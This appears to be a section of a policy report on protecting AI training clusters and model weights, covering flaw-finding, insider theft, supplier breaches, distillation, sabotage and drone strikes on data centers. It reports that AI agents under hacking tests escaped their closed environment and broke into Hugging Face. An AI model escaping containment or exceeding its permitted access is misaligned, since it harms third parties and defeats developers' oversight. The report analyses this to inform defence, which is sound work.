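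### Searching for flaws in a training cluster

Unlike the owner of an office network, the owner of a training cluster already has the chips for a large search. If 1 percent of a cluster of 100,000 chips is idle at any time, the owner has 8.8 million spare chip-hours a year. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the same computing power would cost an attacker $17.5 million. That is more than the whole budget of an OC4 operation, though far less than the $1 billion available to an OC5 operation.

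The owner is probably weakest at repairs. Much of a cluster's basic software is firmware, the code built into chips, network equipment and the small controllers on each server. The manufacturer usually has to write the fix, and installing it can mean stopping machines that a training run needs. Suppose the owner finds a flaw, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding the same one on any given day. The chance that the attacker finds it before the fix is installed is 5 percent if the fix takes a day, 30 percent if it takes a week, and 79 percent if it waits 30 days for the next planned stop. Spending more on finding flaws doesn't shorten that wait. In the meantime, owners can block access to the faulty part, which is easier if few people and programs could already reach it.

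The owner can also make the most important programs small and simple, such as those that control access to the weights or enforce the limit on outgoing data. Withers's claim about an almost endless supply of flaws applies to complex software written in the usual way. Engineers could rewrite these smaller programs in a safer programming language, or prove mathematically that they meet a written specification. No amount of searching would then let an attacker find a way to make a proven program break its specification. This corresponds to the end of the scaling curve described earlier that favours the defender, where the defender has found every flaw.

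But a proof covers only the properties in its specification. It doesn't protect against faulty hardware or a stolen administrator's key, and engineers can't easily prove the correctness of training software that they change every day. Zero Energy simulates an ordinary Windows network, so its results don't show how well a small proven core would resist attack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed test environment, but they found previously unknown flaws, escaped, and entered Hugging Face's working network, according to *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen.

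Booz Allen counts this incident as a complete real-world attack that AI carried out on its own. Because the ranges are simulations, the incident is better evidence that such agents can break into a company's real network, but a single case is weak evidence of how often they would succeed.

An attacker could afford to run many AI agents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, a thousand agents working continuously for three days would cost roughly $790,000, which is within the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation. By comparison, even an OC4 operation has only 100 people. Many of the agents would probably repeat each other's work, so they would accomplish much less than a thousand specialists.

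The incident is also evidence about how well a developer can contain its own systems. A developer can't fix flaws it doesn't know about, so an agent that can find new ones may escape an environment that looked secure when the developer built it.

An agent in a developer's own cluster starts with some of an insider's access. Companies that use spare chips to search for flaws would be running many skilled attackers close to what they want to protect, so a containment failure could do more harm than the search does good. The attack shows that a company can't assume its limits on outside connections will hold against its own models. But it didn't involve stealing OpenAI's weights, and a test environment may have weaker controls than the systems that store them. OpenAI states that Astra, which scored well on Zero Energy, was not involved.

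### Whether a gang can now do the work of a state

RAND defines its attacker levels by resources, so a criminal gang that uses AI agents is still OC3 if it has ten people and $1 million. But such a gang may now be able to do more. At about $11 an hour, $1 million buys around 92,000 hours of work by an agent, nearly half of the roughly 200,000 hours that the 100 people in an OC4 operation work in a year. An agent may get more or less done in an hour than a specialist, depending on the task.

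Automation would help most with attacks that depend on skilled digital work, such as using many zero-days or finding a less secure copy of sensitive data. RAND's experts scored OC4 attackers two points above OC3 on both. Models that find new routes through a network for a few hundred dollars could plausibly narrow both gaps. They can do much less to help a gang place an agent on a company's staff, and they can't give it a state's legal protection. So automation probably moves OC3 attackers towards OC4 in digital break-ins but leaves them well short in operations that need people on site. A defence that could stop OC3 attackers in 2024 may therefore no longer stop a gang.

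Reports of real attacks are less dramatic so far. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC said the attackers were exploiting known kinds of weakness, and that AI gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. This fits an increase in ordinary attacks better than the arrival of gangs with state-level abilities, although the most skilled attackers are also the least likely to be noticed.

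AISI did not measure how much these models could help a human attacker. A direct test would compare criminal-level hackers working with and without them. Testing an agent on a cyber range with a working security team would show whether it can stay hidden as well as a state's hackers can. For the results to apply to AI companies, the range would also have to resemble a training cluster, and the attacker would have to get a very large file out through a limited connection.

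## The record of thefts and intrusions at AI companies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of anyone stealing an AI model's weights as of December 2025. No leading developer appears to have reported one since. The closest case is an October 2026 breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. Criminals seem to have accessed some of its customers' models.

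Outsiders learn of a theft only if a company, a court or the thief makes it public. On September 30, 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in the US Congress, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). The companies did not immediately comment, and no reply to Khanna seems to have become public by late November.

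### Two leaks without a break-in

Companies have lost control of model weights at least twice without a break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted a copy on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user published a model that turned out to come from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an old model.

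In both cases the developer had voluntarily handed over the weights, so the leaks are evidence about whether recipients can be trusted, not whether intruders can be kept out. The files' size gave little protection. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which takes about three hours to send at 100 megabits per second. The leaks became known because whoever posted the files wanted other people to have them, whereas a spy would want to keep them from others.

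### Intrusions at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024. OpenAI has not published how the hacker got in, how long the hacker had access or how the company noticed.

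Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer with authorized access, spent about a year from May 2022 uploading confidential files to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. The files came to more than 2,000 pages, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), and covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

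That year a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded a company in China that proposed to build systems for training large models. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors alleged that he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China to make it seem he was at the office. According to the indictment, Google first questioned him in December 2023, after he uploaded more files from China. Google found the earlier uploads only after learning that he had presented himself to investors as the head of the Chinese company.

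A limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed him down. At 100 kilobytes per second, a terabyte of weights would take months to send, but two thousand pages of plain text, about 6 megabytes, would take one minute. Even if diagrams made the files a hundred times larger, sending them would take less than two hours.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out part of the conviction in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus a day, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to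 NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

Ding is appealing, and in October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The case shows that a single insider could take valuable know-how from Google for a year, but it is weak evidence of what a state can do. A sentence of less than a year may not do much to deter the next insider, at least one who expects to build a company on the secrets.

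State hackers have broken into Microsoft's email service at least twice. In mid-2023, a Chinese group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of Microsoft customers, including American officials. The US State Department noticed the intrusion and alerted Microsoft. A government review found in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

Then, from late November 2023, hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service read the email of some of Microsoft's senior executives and its security and legal staff. They got in by guessing the password of an old test account that didn't have two-factor authentication. Microsoft discovered the intrusion on January 12, 2024, about seven weeks after it began, and said the hackers had at first been looking for what the company knew about them. In March it added that they had used information from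 the emails to access some of its source code. There is no public evidence that either group looked for AI models, although Microsoft is a large AI developer and hosts OpenAI's models.

### Breaches through suppliers

Attackers have also reached AI companies' data through the firms that serve them. In November 2025, an attacker broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company, and copied the names and email addresses of people who used OpenAI's developer platform. The attacker did not enter OpenAI's own systems. The attackers in such cases appear to have been people, except in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which test agents carried out and OpenAI (2026) investigated with outside advisers.

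On October 6, 2026, the AI company Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. Its investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a second breach that started on October 23 at a cloud provider hosting the company's research machines. The next day the intruders used the provider to get into those machines and run their own program.

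The first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Seyfferth's *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (2026) and the Russian business magazine Инк both list model weights among the affected data. If the criminals copied them, the statement that nobody has documented a theft of weights is out of date for the industry as a whole, though it would still hold for the leading developers. Fireworks mainly gives its customers access to open-weight models, so the files were probably adapted versions of models that anyone can download.

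The breach then spread to Fireworks' customers. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to some stored data. An attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions and found login details in a few of them. The attacker used another stolen credential to put a tampered copy of the AI programming extension Claude Code on Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. Engineers at AI developers rely on tools like this, so an attacker could use the same route to get much closer to a leading model.

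A smaller case from November shows that confidential computing may not protect data from flaws in the software that handles it. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) describes an attacker who exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, on one of NEAR AI's servers. The breach mainly exposed the account details of about 100 users. But the attacker could also have read users' requests, including confidential ones, because SGLang was running inside the protected environment. An attacker with that access could presumably read the model's weights too.

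### Distillation as a substitute for theft

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that, according to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used pools of accounts to get around usage limits, and resellers to hide where the requests came from.

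Buying the outputs of a rival's model is a very cheap way to learn from it. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens cost $150,000, well within the budget of a criminal gang as defined on RAND's scale of attackers. The text takes up about 40 gigabytes and leaves the developer's systems as ordinary answers to paying customers.

A state that can distil a model has less to gain from stealing it. Suppose the weights would be worth $1 billion to the state and a distilled substitute $700 million. Stealing the weights would then add only $300 million. If the theft had a 50 percent chance of success, the state could justify spending up to $150 million on the attempt, compared with $500 million if it had no substitute.

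Distillation is only a partial substitute for stealing weights, however. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 1,500 times as many as in the example, so a company still has to build a strong model of its own before a rival's answers can improve it. Developers also hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI disrupted a campaign that had been trying since July 1, 2026 to make its models reveal this reasoning, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*. It is also harder to copy abilities that a model has been trained to withhold, and outsiders can't distill an unreleased model at all. The incentive to steal weights is therefore probably strongest for unreleased models and for withheld skills such as hacking.

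Developers can also make a distilled model a worse substitute for stolen weights. The agencies advise them to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, or to switch the customer to a weaker model without saying so. If this cut the value of the substitute in the example from $700 million to $300 million, a theft attempt would be worth up to $350 million instead of $150 million. So a company that gets better at blocking distillation may also need to protect its weights better.

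China disputes the accusations. Its embassy called similar White House claims in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. There is fairly good evidence that somebody has been querying American models on a large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported campaigns, and Google has described one of 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Who was behind each campaign is less certain. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the July operators to people associated with Moonshot, but couldn't tell whether all the operators belonged together. The agencies say only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the activity, according to MeriTalk.

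The most doubtful claim is about how much distillation matters. The agencies wrote that it forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, in a passage that CyberScoop quotes. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Counting requests can't show how much distillation helped, because that depends on how good the Chinese models would have been without the extracted answers. Only their makers could run that comparison. The American companies that supply much of the evidence also compete with the firms they accuse.

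The agencies also object that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research. Buying 10 billion tokens of model answers would have added about 3 percent, so the omission is large only if it includes what American developers spent on making those answers good.

### What the silence can mean

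The lack of reported thefts from leading developers could mean that their defences work, that no capable attacker has tried hard, or that thefts have happened without the public knowing.

If the defences work, companies should be stopping intruders before they reach the weights and detecting them quickly. The OpenAI hacker did not reach the models, but may not have tried to. Companies have a poor record on detection. Google took about 19 months to find Ding's first uploads. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Uber, another Fireworks customer, says its alerts never fired while an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data. The companies that Thiergart placed at around SL2 in 2025 are also unlikely to have been stopping the best state hackers. Good defences are a more plausible reason why hobbyists have failed.

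Capable intruders have been taking things other than model weights, as we would expect if nobody has tried hard to steal weights. The Russian group that broke into Microsoft wanted emails about itself. The criminals who broke into Fireworks took billing data and credentials, which are easier to turn into money than weights. Google's security researchers describe a growing trade in hijacked access to AI models, in which thieves resell the use of a victim's account and leave the victim with the charges. Greig reports that such charges have exceeded $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million at some organisations. A gang that can sell access to a leading model this way has little reason to steal the weights and find the hardware to run them. Chinese companies have apparently gained a good deal from distillation. If this explanation is right, serious attempts will follow once the weights offer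 something that cheaper methods don't, and a company may get little warning of that.

If thefts are happening in secret, some of the known cases should have been discovered only after a long delay, and some by outsiders by accident. The delays in the known cases vary a lot.

| Intrusion | Time until the victim noticed | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff forum, early 2023 | Not published | More than a year |
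| Google's data center designs, from May 2022 | About 19 months | About 21 months |
| Microsoft executives' email, from November 2023 | About 7 weeks | About 8 weeks |
| Fireworks' research machines, October 24, 2026 | Same day | 16 days |

These are only the cases that came to light, so the typical delay may well be longer. A victim that discovers a breach quickly may still not know what was taken. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, heard of the breach on November 2 and at first believed that it affected only synthetic test data. Notion did not confirm until November 8 that the attackers had real customers' conversations.

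The closest parallel to a secret theft of model weights is the theft of Microsoft's signing key. A state copied the key without Microsoft noticing, and the theft was discovered only because the thieves used the key against a customer that was monitoring for intrusions. A state that ran a stolen model on its own machines might never expose the theft this way.

Disclosure rules also bias the public record towards thefts of personal data. Companies that lose such data usually have a legal duty to tell those affected, so the public hears about stolen drivers' licences and email addresses. A file of weights isn't personal data in the ordinary sense, and a company about to raise money has good reason to keep its theft quiet. According to RAND's experts, most top-level state attacks stay secret anyway.

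The more likely a theft is to become public, the more reassuring the absence of reports should be. An analyst might initially consider one theft as likely as none, and then learn that nobody has reported any.

| Chance that a theft would have become public | Analyst's estimate that one happened, after hearing of none |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

Criminals who stole a leading model's weights would probably try to sell them or demand a ransom, so the lower rows seem about right for them, and the lack of public reports is decent evidence that no gang has succeeded. The top row may be closer for a state intelligence service, in which case the lack of reports is almost no evidence about whether one has succeeded.

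The record is also short. If five companies had weights worth stealing throughout 2023, 2024 and 2025, it covers 15 company-years. Even if every theft became public, a record with no thefts would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a risk of up to 18 percent per company per year. That is higher than the risk allowed by the forum participant's definition of "state-proof", which is between 5 and 11 percent a year. If only half of thefts became public, the upper limit would be 36 percent, and if one in ten did, the record would set no upper limit.

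Answers to Khanna's question about attempts could distinguish between the explanations better than another year without a reported theft. If the companies described stopping many intruders close to the weights, that would be evidence that their defences work. If they said they knew of no attempts, that would be much harder to interpret, because a company would say so whether nobody had attacked it or it had failed to detect the attacks.

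## Cases of sabotage, military attack and seizure

Nobody appears to have documented deliberate sabotage of a leading company's training run. The best-studied case of hidden sabotage is still Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's centrifuges at Natanz. The evidence on physical attack is much more direct, because in 2026 drones hit data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia, including buildings that housed AI supercomputers.

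### Stuxnet and the price of staying hidden

Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators recordings of normal readings. It interfered only occasionally, and Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, so the staff had ordinary explanations for the losses. A Belarusian security company found this version in June 2010, about a year after it began to spread. Ralph Langner, a German engineer who analyzed the code, estimated that half or more of the development cost went into hiding the attack.

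Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. David Sanger of The New York Times reported that officials in the Obama administration estimated the delay to Iran's nuclear program at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London disputed this in 2013, noting that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew over the same period. That capacity might have grown faster without the attack, but nobody can observe this, so the length of the delay remains a guess.

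Slayton judges that Stuxnet cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and concluded that each side thought its stake was worth about a hundred times what it spent. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that such weapons are so hard to build that they favor strong states over weak ones. He also thought they appeal most to states that want to avoid open war.

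Some of what hid Stuxnet would also hide sabotage of a training cluster, because chips there already fail daily. The MAIM proposal, quoted in DatacenterDynamics, notes that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without bugs, "providing cover to many cyberattacks".

The false readings used at Natanz would be harder to repeat against an AI developer. Operators at Natanz relied on instruments that the attackers controlled, and they couldn't check a centrifuge's work elsewhere. An AI developer can test a checkpoint on separate machines, so a saboteur would have to control those machines too or do damage that the tests don't measure.

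The attackers also reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges of the type used at Natanz. A saboteur could rent the same chips an AI company uses, but would have to steal the company's private training software before rehearsing on it. Engineers change that software frequently, whereas Natanz ran the same industrial controllers for years. A training run lasts months, so an attacker who needs a year to prepare has to start before the run does.

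An AI cluster that costs $50 billion and lasts five years provides $10 billion worth of work a year. If a saboteur spent $1 billion, the reported cost of Stuxnet, on secretly wasting a tenth of that work, the sabotage would have to go undetected for a full year before the owner's loss matched the cost of the operation. A state willing to attack openly can do more damage for far less money.

### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centers

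Iran began firing drones at the Gulf the day after the United States and Israel opened their war on it. In the first days of March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and one that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*. The company had guards, fences, cameras and alarms to protect against intruders, but these cannot stop a drone.

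Amazon said that week that recovery in the Emirates was progressing. Six months later, the Abu Dhabi and Bahrain facilities were still mostly offline. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported more than 130 disrupted services in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, with five restored at each.

In September, Amazon announced that it couldn't restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones (groups of data centers meant to fail independently of each other). Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, adds that damage across several zones had effectively taken the whole Bahrain region offline. A second Bahrain site was damaged in April, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Amazon is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and has promised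 its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence of the strike, and neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials confirmed it. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had already been offline for months, so the outage doesn't show whether the strike happened.

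Iranian officials have continued their threats. In October the speaker of parliament warned governments and companies in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI firms he accused of aiding attacks on Iran. The country's security chief said that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

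The threat of attack can disrupt data center projects that are never hit. Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox compared data centers to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, where hitting two scares off the others. The effect so far is mixed. Construction on more than $100 billion of Gulf AI projects has generally continued, but OpenAI hadn't signed its expected lease at the Emirates' largest planned AI complex by September, and a consultant told EnterpriseAM that several developers' boards had become more cautious about new investment.

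### Strikes on Russia's AI supercomputers

The Amazon sites were ordinary cloud facilities. The closest thing yet to an attack on a training cluster came in October 2026, when Ukraine responded to a series of Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers.

On October 8, Ukrainian drones hit a data center in Sasovo belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. It housed Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, two of the company's three supercomputers, which had trained its language model YandexGPT. Drones struck Yandex's Kaluga data center a day later and, on October 11, its Vladimir data center, which housed the third supercomputer. Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026) also lists an AI hub of Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and a site that served the social network VKontakte. The Sasovo data center occupies part of a machine-tool factory that supplies the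 defence industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*, so it isn't certain that Ukraine was aiming at the computers there.

Yandex told Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it was moving them to separate sites. In Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), four specialists disputed the claim that the machines were undamaged. The buildings draw in outside air for cooling, so smoke could have carried soot onto the circuit boards even where the fire didn't reach. Soot conducts electricity and can short-circuit a board. Cleaning could take months, and replacing the American chips could take years because of shortages.

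Yandex has a commercial reason to play down the damage. The specialists based their assessment on the design of the buildings, apparently without having inspected the machines. Moving the computers is consistent with both accounts. If Yandex is right, a fire can wreck a building but leave its most valuable equipment usable.

The wider damage is better established. The sites hit in October held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Operators had restored most services by mid-November, though full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex said it had permanently lost 3 percent of the affected cloud customers' data.

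Yandex had held drills for losing one of its six data centers, but it lost three in four days. A company can treat site failures as separate events when it plans for accidents, but not when it plans for an enemy who chooses which sites to attack together.

Russia's defence ministry said that its drones hit a data center in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on December 2, 2026, and that Ukraine's army had used the center to process intelligence and satellite images. CNews, a Russian technology site, reported that the extent of the damage was unknown.

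### What a strike costs each side

Calculating a cost-exchange ratio for such attacks requires prices for the drone, whatever shoots it down and the target. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, has used a price of $35,000 for a Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia also builds. US Army budgets put the newest Patriot interceptor missile at about $4 million. Hindustan Times puts the cost of AI capacity at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, most of it for chips.

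The table compares the price of an attack with four measures of the defender's cost. It assumes a one-gigawatt site with a five-year working life, so six idle months waste about $5 billion. It excludes repair costs.

| Attack | What the defender's cost covers | Attacker pays | Defender pays | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drone | One Patriot interceptor | $35,000 | $4 million | 1 to 114 |
| One drone | One small interceptor drone, at an assumed $5,000 | $35,000 | $5,000 | 7 to 1 |
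| 100 drones | The whole site idle for six months | $3.5 million | $5 billion | 1 to 1,400 |
| 100 drones | A tenth of the site idle for six months | $3.5 million | $500 million | 1 to 140 |

The attacker does much better in three of the four rows. The exception matters because Ukrainian companies already make small interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each. If these can reliably stop a Shahed, the attacker pays more per drone than the defender does.

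An interceptor can be worth firing even if it costs far more than the drone it destroys. If a drone that gets through has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping the whole site for six months, it does $5 million of damage on average, which is more than the $4 million price of a Patriot missile. By September, Iran had fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates. If all of them had been $35,000 drones, Iran would have spent $98 million, and firing one Patriot at each would have cost $11.2 billion. The defense would have cost over a hundred times as much as the attack, but under 5 percent of the price of the five gigawatts of AI capacity that the Emirates plan to build.

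The supply of interceptors may limit defenders more than money does. Fortune notes that the war with Iran has drained stocks of Patriot interceptors and left Ukraine short of them. A data center's owner has to compete with cities and power stations for the ones that exist.

Air defence also has to work nearly every time. Even if it stops 99 percent of drones, an attacker who spends $3.5 million to send 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

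The Gladstone report of April 2025 described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that would take at least six months to repair. These cases only partly test that claim, but the repair time now looks reasonable. Amazon's sites were still mostly offline after six months, and the estimate for Russia is of the same order. However, a company may also delay rebuilding while a war continues.

The figure for the attack's price is less well supported. One drone costs about that much, and Fortune reports that a relatively light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data center. But an attacker also has to pay for the drones that miss. Dividing the full price of a $98 million campaign between the two Amazon sites in the Emirates gives $49 million per site. That is surely too high, since most of the weapons were aimed at other targets. The true figure lies between the price of one drone and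 $49 million. Even $49 million is about one hundredth of the loss from a gigawatt site left idle for six months.

Gladstone's scenario also concerned a data center in the United States, which drones launched from Iran can't reach. An attacker there would have to smuggle in people or weapons, and the cost of doing so can't be estimated from the Gulf strikes. *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks*, a report summary by the OECD, points to the hardware that American data centers buy from China. If China were the attacker, it could prolong repairs just by refusing to sell replacement parts.

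### How a training cluster differs from a cloud site

A leading training cluster is a bigger target than any data center yet hit. The one that Ukrainian drones struck at Kaluga, Russia's largest, draws 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. A one-gigawatt campus draws about 16 times as much. Its chips are spread over many halls, so one small warhead would destroy few of them directly, but the halls share substations, large transformers and cooling plant. Destroying a transformer could stop undamaged machines, and a replacement can take years to arrive.

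New AI clusters mostly use liquid cooling because their chips run so hot. The specialists in Meduza's article thought liquid-cooled parts were better protected in a fire than parts cooled by outside air. But the pumps and cooling towers that remove the heat are still outside.

Cloud companies can design for failure better than the builders of a training cluster can. Amazon divides each region into at least three zones, and if one data center fails, others normally take over its work. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame warned in an AP report that losing several centers in one zone could leave too little capacity for all the work. Spreading work across data centers suits services that run as many small, separate jobs, but a training run is one very large job that stops when a big enough part of the cluster fails.

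Data loss, by contrast, is easy for a developer to limit. Some Amazon and Yandex customers lost data permanently because they kept no copy elsewhere. A developer who sends a checkpoint to another site every hour loses at most an hour of training, but still needs somewhere to continue it.

Suppose a training run has four months left when a strike closes the cluster for six. Without a second site, the run finishes after ten months. If the developer can continue at half speed elsewhere, it completes three months' worth of work during the repairs and finishes after seven, so the delay is three months instead of six. To do this, the developer needs the checkpoint, a second large block of chips, and the ability to clear other work off those chips at short notice.

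That capacity may not exist, especially in a country whose other sites are also under attack. Sources for the newspaper Kommersant estimated that about 90 percent of Russia's cloud resources were in use in November, and Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of spare data center capacity, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). A one-gigawatt cluster would need about 20 times Moscow's spare capacity.

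### Spreading out, digging in and shooting back

Spreading capacity across several sites has the best record of any defense so far. According to a Scientific American account carried by Interfax-Ukraine, a Russian strike destroyed a Kyiv data center of the hosting company MiroHost on September 23, but only about one customer in 20 was affected because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Yandex did not have this option because Russia requires companies to keep data inside the country.

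Distance helped protect MiroHost's backup, and so did its location in a NATO country, which Russia would have had to attack to reach it. Amazon's zones within a region are also separate, but they all lie within 100 kilometers of each other, which protects against a fire or flood but is far too close for a war.

The Emirates are considering whether to replace their planned 26-square-kilometer AI campus with a network of data centers across the country. An attacker would need more drones to do the same damage, although every site would still be within reach of Iran. The change wouldn't affect the first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster whose intended tenant is OpenAI. Dispersal also slows training if the sites have to work together on one model.

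Burying a cluster protects its chips better than its power and cooling, because it must still take in electricity and release heat at the surface, where an attacker can aim. Ukraine is moving some of its digital infrastructure underground, and officials in the Emirates have raised the idea. If burial added 10% to the price of a $50 billion site (an assumed figure), it would have to prevent one complete six-month shutdown during the site's life to pay for itself. A shutdown that long is conceivable in the Gulf, but in most places the expense would be hard to justify.

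Cheaper measures are easier to justify. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centers, recommends screens around exposed equipment such as generators and fans. Other options are nets that catch drones and jammers that disrupt their navigation. Measures costing $5 million would break even if they lowered the chance of a six-month shutdown by only 0.1 percentage points.

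Companies can pay for walls and nets to protect against drones, but aviation law generally bars them from jamming drones or shooting them down without official permission. Jamming also fails against some newer drones, which use no radio link. Companies therefore depend on the state for air defence. Russia's state couldn't provide enough of it, and Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Fortune that the country has too little for its size.

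**Spare parts** shorten repairs whatever the attacker uses, though they don't prevent a strike. On the same assumptions as before, each idle day at a one-gigawatt site wastes about $27 million. A store of transformers, switchgear and pumps, also assumed to cost $100 million, would pay for itself if it shortened one outage by four days. Owners would have to keep it away from the site, or the same raid could destroy it. Spare chips would be harder to justify because a full replacement set would cost nearly as much as the cluster.

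A campus in the Gulf and one in Texas face such different threats that one standard of protection can't suit both. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls data centers "soft targets" and told EnterpriseAM that hardening them is possible but expensive enough to undermine the case for building in the Gulf. Owners can get much of the benefit of air defense, without buying it, by moving a cluster out of range.

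### Seizure by a host, an occupier or one's own government

As of early December 2026, no government or armed force appears to have seized an AI training cluster, so the evidence has to come from other valuable assets that states have seized.

A host state can take control of a company without using soldiers. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. An Amsterdam court then suspended the chief executive and put nearly all the owner's shares under independent management. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's factory in China, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order seven weeks after issuing it.

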